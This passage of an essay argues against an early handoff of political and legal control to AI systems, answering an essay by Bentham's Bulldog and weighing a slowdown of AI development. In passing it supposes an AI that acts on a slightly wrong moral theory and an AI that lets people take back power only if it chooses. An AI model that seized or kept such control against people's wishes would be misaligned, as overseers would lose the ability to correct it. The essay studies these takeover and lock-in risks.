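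The essay also rejects a human veto, on the grounds that giving an amateur a veto over Magnus Carlsen's chess moves would only make him play worse. But Carlsen and the amateur agree on what counts as winning, whereas the philosophers who are supposed to assess the AIs disagree about the questions the AIs are meant to answer. The damage that moral mistakes can do is also as much a reason against a handoff as for one, because an AI with a slightly wrong theory could lose nearly everything too, and would be much better than people at putting that theory into practice.

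Bentham's Bulldog takes the risk of lock-in seriously and would like a legal process for people to take power back, at least if the handoff comes early. Yet Bentham's Bulldog also says that a full handoff would require giving AIs control over the legal system, so the AIs would run the process that could remove them. Bentham's Bulldog sees no obvious reason why this is riskier than leaving power with people, who might hand it over later. But keeping power is easier to reverse, because people can always decide to hand it over next year, whereas they can take it back from a far more capable AI only if the AI lets them.

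This favours waiting, and so do the essay's own assumptions. If most of the value lies in distant space, which would take a very long time to reach, another fifty years of testing would probably lose very little of it. The case for an early handoff therefore depends mainly on speed, because within those fifty years people might face decisions they can't make well.

### Buying time

Another way to deal with that problem is to slow down AI, as Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for in his September 2026 essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He proposed three steps: outside evaluators who work inside AI companies, coordination within the industry on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed only to the first, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised to match it, according to the news agency ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion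 to slow pace of AI development...* (2026).

Halving the pace of technological change would help the citizens' assembly as much as doubling the speed of deliberation. Slowing technological change wouldn't require anyone to trust an AI's moral judgement, and people could still choose a handoff later. Bentham's Bulldog worries that efforts to prevent a handoff now make it less likely ever to happen, but a delay that people use to test the six conditions could make a good handoff more likely.

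A slowdown would delay useful inventions, including medical treatments. It also has to include rivals. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if only some countries give up the economic benefits of AI, the most powerful economies may end up being those whose people have the least influence. They expect limits on AI to serve mostly as stopgaps, because the more value a limit sacrifices, the stronger the incentive to get around it. Outside evaluators can tell the public what a company is building, but their findings won't slow the company down unless someone acts on them.

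Slower development of new models also wouldn't stop organisations from handing over more decisions to the ones they have. Cigna didn't need an advanced model to reduce a doctor's review to a signature, and a benefits office could do the same with software it already owns.
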